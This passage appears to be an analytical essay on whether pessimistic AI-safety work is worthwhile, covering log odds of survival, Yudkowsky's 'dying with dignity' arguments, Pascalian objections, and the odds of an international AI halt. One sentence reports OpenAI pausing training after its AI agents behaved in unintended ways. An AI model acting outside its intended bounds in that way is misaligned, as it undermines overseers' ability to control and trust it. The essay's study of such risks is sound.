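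A commenter pointed out that maximising log odds can't be the ultimate goal. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a definite 0.5%. But the coin toss's average log odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so a person maximising log odds would turn it down. They might even avoid finding out how bad the situation is, because learning the answer lowers their average log odds in the same way.

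Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should aim to raise the probability of survival, and that they should pursue log odds only in the short run, while the chance is low and they expect more opportunities to multiply it. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more bets, and so refuses one with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing it all. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where a given gain in log odds raises the probability most. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard, which makes sense only if some bits of log odds are worth more than others.

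Log odds are useful for choosing the next step in a long campaign, but they don't show that the campaign is worth joining. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and adds one bit to the log odds of survival, which roughly doubles the chance of survival when that chance is small. Counting only people alive now, the project does 40 times as much good as spending the same money on bed nets if the chance starts at 0.1%, but only a twenty-fifth as much if it starts at one in a million.

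The scale may help people keep going, since they can add a bit even if they can't expect to save the world. Whether it does seems to depend on the person. One reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that it had persuaded two out of three friends, including the student, not to try. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But its author finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing and says it wouldn't help them do that, though other people may react differently.

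### Assuming whatever would make a plan work

People who think success is unlikely are often tempted to assume something that would make it more likely. A researcher whose plan works only if AI develops slowly might argue that everyone will die anyway if it develops fast, so it makes sense to plan as if it will be slow.

This is good reasoning in a card game. A player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as if it will be. (Card players call such a card an "out".) But the player makes only one assumption, knows roughly how many aces are left, and usually loses nothing extra if that assumption is wrong.

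Yudkowsky thought people facing a catastrophe rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another possibility that would doom them, they assume it isn't true either. Suppose the researcher also assumes that today's safety methods will work on far more capable AI, and that companies will listen to warnings. If each of the three assumptions has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 125. A plan that needs all three, and would then work half the time, has a 1 in 250 chance of working. Someone who has lost track of the assumptions thinks it has a 50% chance, and might reject a duller plan that needs none of them and has a 1% chance of working.

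He also argued that some unexpected good luck is much more likely than the specific luck a plan requires. People who keep facing the facts will be better placed to use whatever luck comes, because they will have built skills, teams and trust that are useful in many situations. Desperate plans can also do harm. One participant in the discussion gave the example of someone arguing for a third world war because it would leave a 2% chance of solving alignment.

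This advice seems to conflict with expected value. Another commenter noted that someone who might be wrong about how bad things are should favour work that would be useful if they are wrong. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 50%. Doubling the odds of survival adds 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second. The average gain is about 1.8 points, and 95% of it comes from the case the donor considers unlikely. The donor should therefore choose projects mostly for how well they would do in the hopeful case. The donor avoids the mistake Yudkowsky describes by keeping in mind that the hopeful case has only a 10% chance.

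Yudkowsky went further. He claimed that in a field this unfamiliar, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has a 0% chance, and that even one that looks certain to him has perhaps a 50% chance. This is a much harsher correction for optimism than most, and he had no record of similar plans to base it on. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly everything anyone was trying in 2022. It is more useful as a warning about plans that nobody can test in advance.

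He gave the same warning about lying, or doing anything else people would normally consider wrong, to improve the odds slightly. A commenter objected that breaking moral rules would be justified if it improved the odds by even 1 in 100,000. Another participant passed on Yudkowsky's answer that when people estimate gains that small, they are often wrong about whether the effect is good or bad. If an estimate of +1 in 100,000 has a typical error of 1 in 10,000, and errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 46% chance that the action makes survival less likely, while the damage to other people's trust is much more certain.

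### Turning the Pascalian objection round

A reader of the 2022 post anticipated Thornley's point that a high baseline risk doesn't answer the Pascalian objection if people have almost no chance of averting the catastrophe. Another reader thought voting wasn't Pascalian, because a group of voters has a good chance of winning together. But this reader also thought a whole movement could be the victim of a Pascal's mugging if it was very unlikely that anyone would solve the problem.

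Daniel Speyer develops the objection in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter celebration. He thinks the usual Pascalian criticism of AI safety attacks an argument that no major advocate of AI safety makes. But if the odds of survival are as bad as Yudkowsky says, he argues, appealing to how wonderful the future could be is "just another pascalian fallacy". A beggar who promises a utopia for five dollars is making the same kind of offer as one who threatens a disaster. Speyer also rejects the idea that people have nothing to lose by forcing themselves to be optimistic, since they could lose their commitment to the truth and perhaps their last chance to enjoy life.

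The objection is a fair criticism of people who consider only how much is at stake. It is weaker against someone who has also weighed the effort involved, as Speyer's own example suggests. He puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million and still thinks people should wear a seat belt.

Believing that a catastrophe is near also reduces the value of the alternatives. Suppose a donor is almost certain that everyone will die in ten years. Bed nets would then give a child about ten more years of life instead of sixty, while averting the catastrophe would give everyone now alive perhaps 35 more years on average. Measured in years of life, spending $1 billion on prevention would match spending it on bed nets if the chance of success were about 1 in 140,000. The earlier calculation, which assumed that children saved from malaria would live out their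 lives, gave 1 in 40,000. A donor who wants to help others should therefore accept a somewhat lower chance of success as they become more pessimistic. Someone weighing the work against their own enjoyment may reasonably require a higher chance, since they have fewer years left to enjoy.

Speyer also doubts that the odds are so low, because a person's best model may give much lower odds than their overall estimate should. Even a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong raises the overall chance of survival to about 1%, if survival is 20% likely in that case.

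A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* listed five ways humanity might survive: nobody builds a superintelligent AI, ordinary training makes it safe, better methods make it safe, a near-disaster persuades people to shut it down, or it turns out to be unable to kill everyone. The critic's estimates implied a 2.6% chance that all five fail. If each had a 90% chance of failing if the ones before it failed, the chance that all five fail would be 59%. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% must be at least 99.9% sure that each one will fail. Few forecasts about new technology deserve that much confidence, although a pessimist could reply that some of the five were never real possibilities.

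### The earlier refusal of long odds

In 2013, Yudkowsky refused to take on long-term projects with no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If in 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival below 1 in 1,000, his estimate was close to that limit and may have been below it.

Perhaps the limit always depended on the alternatives. His main reason for it was that something with better odds should be available, and by 2022 he could no longer see any such option. His colleague at MIRI defended him by arguing that it is silly to pursue a one-in-a-million chance of improving the future when another project has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but that a 1% chance of survival is far too high for humanity to give up. The colleague agreed that at absurdly small odds, hard work would obviously not be worthwhile.

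Commenters asked why people shouldn't switch to other threats that they had a better chance of stopping. If the aim is humanity's long-term survival, a low chance of surviving AI limits how much work on other threats can help. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving AI and a 95% chance of surviving everything else, or 0.95% overall. Removing every other danger raises the total to 1%. Doubling the odds of surviving AI raises it to almost 1.9%, a gain nearly 19 times as large. But doubling those odds may be far harder than removing every other danger.

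Another possibility is that the limit applied to choosing a project, not to abandoning one. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote about what he would "positively engage in", and by 2022 he had been working on AI for about two decades. The knowledge he gained in that time is a reason to continue, even though the time spent is not, since he would probably be much less useful in a new field. This explanation fits his own case better than the advice that went with it, because his colleague also wanted more people to start working on alignment, even if they were pessimistic about succeeding.

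Yudkowsky's estimate had clearly changed, because he and others at MIRI used to call their chance of success "medium". Soares's estimates changed too. According to the colleague, the Financial Times reported in 2014 that Soares saw a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He raised his estimate to at least 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico and later lowered it again. But Yudkowsky's principle seems to have changed less than his estimate. In 2022 he still refused to justify a far-fetched plan by the size of its payoff.

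Yudkowsky's position makes the most sense if his minimum chance of success applies only when something better is available. But such a minimum adds very little, because it only ranks projects, and expected value already does that. Which alternatives count also matters. Yudkowsky was comparing projects that might save humanity's whole future. A donor who is equally willing to prevent malaria always has a dependable alternative, so poor odds are still a reason for that donor to hesitate.

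### The chance of an international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares came to put most of their hope in stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. This priority makes sense to someone who thinks researchers have a 0.1% chance of solving alignment in time. Doubling that chance would add 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. If a halt would save humanity in 80% of cases, a campaign would add the same amount by raising the chance of a halt by 0.125 percentage points.

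They didn't claim that a halt was likely. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people more intelligent instead, and that he didn't expect to live on that planet. He had heard, though, that people outside California were more open to the idea. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, argues that governments can avert catastrophe if they respond aggressively enough. A person could accept that argument while thinking that governments almost certainly won't respond that way.

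Donors have little evidence for estimating the campaign's chances of success. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone replying for the organisation said that past work was a poor guide because its next projects would be unlike anything it had tried before. They suggested treating the book as some evidence that MIRI could succeed at something new.

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 might have changed the odds of success. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks after its AI agents behaved in unintended ways. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. As The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the heads of several rival companies agreed with him.

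Four days later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which reviewed the summer's incidents and asked for "all hands on deck". That appeal would make sense whether they thought a halt had become more likely or less. The same month, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares still considered everyone's death the most likely outcome if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. He added that many AI researchers now accepted a weaker claim, that rushing to build it carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. His own estimate assumes that somebody builds the AI, so a pause gives him no reason to change it. Wider agreement about the danger could make a halt more likely, but neither piece gives a new estimate of that chance.

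A short pause by one company is weak evidence that governments will agree to a long one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes Dario Amodei as still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" at the end of November. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

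Campaigning for an unlikely halt becomes the mistake Yudkowsky warned against only if people forget that it is unlikely and plan as though it will happen. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, accuses some campaigners of something close to this. He writes that before 2023 most people in AI safety thought the chance of a global pause was slim, and that they were right to raise their estimates once the public had seen ChatGPT. But he thinks some of them now want safety-minded companies to stop on their own, whatever their rivals do. In his view, those companies would then give up the fallback of using any lead they have to work on safety just before building superintelligence, in exchange for an "infinitesimal" increase in the chance of a global pause.

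Whether stopping alone is a bad exchange depends on how likely the fallback is to work. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and a pause would have an 80% chance of saving humanity. Stopping alone would raise the chance of a pause to 11% but halve the chance that the fallback works.

| Chance that the fallback works | Overall chance of survival now | After stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
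| 20% | 26% | 17.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 8.8% |

People who think the fallback has a reasonable chance of working should keep it. Someone as pessimistic about it as Yudkowsky was in 2022 loses almost nothing by giving it up, and would gain more from raising the chance of a pause by even one percentage point. Lifland would put off choosing between the fallback and a pause for as long as possible. He wants to pause AI research and development at once and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.
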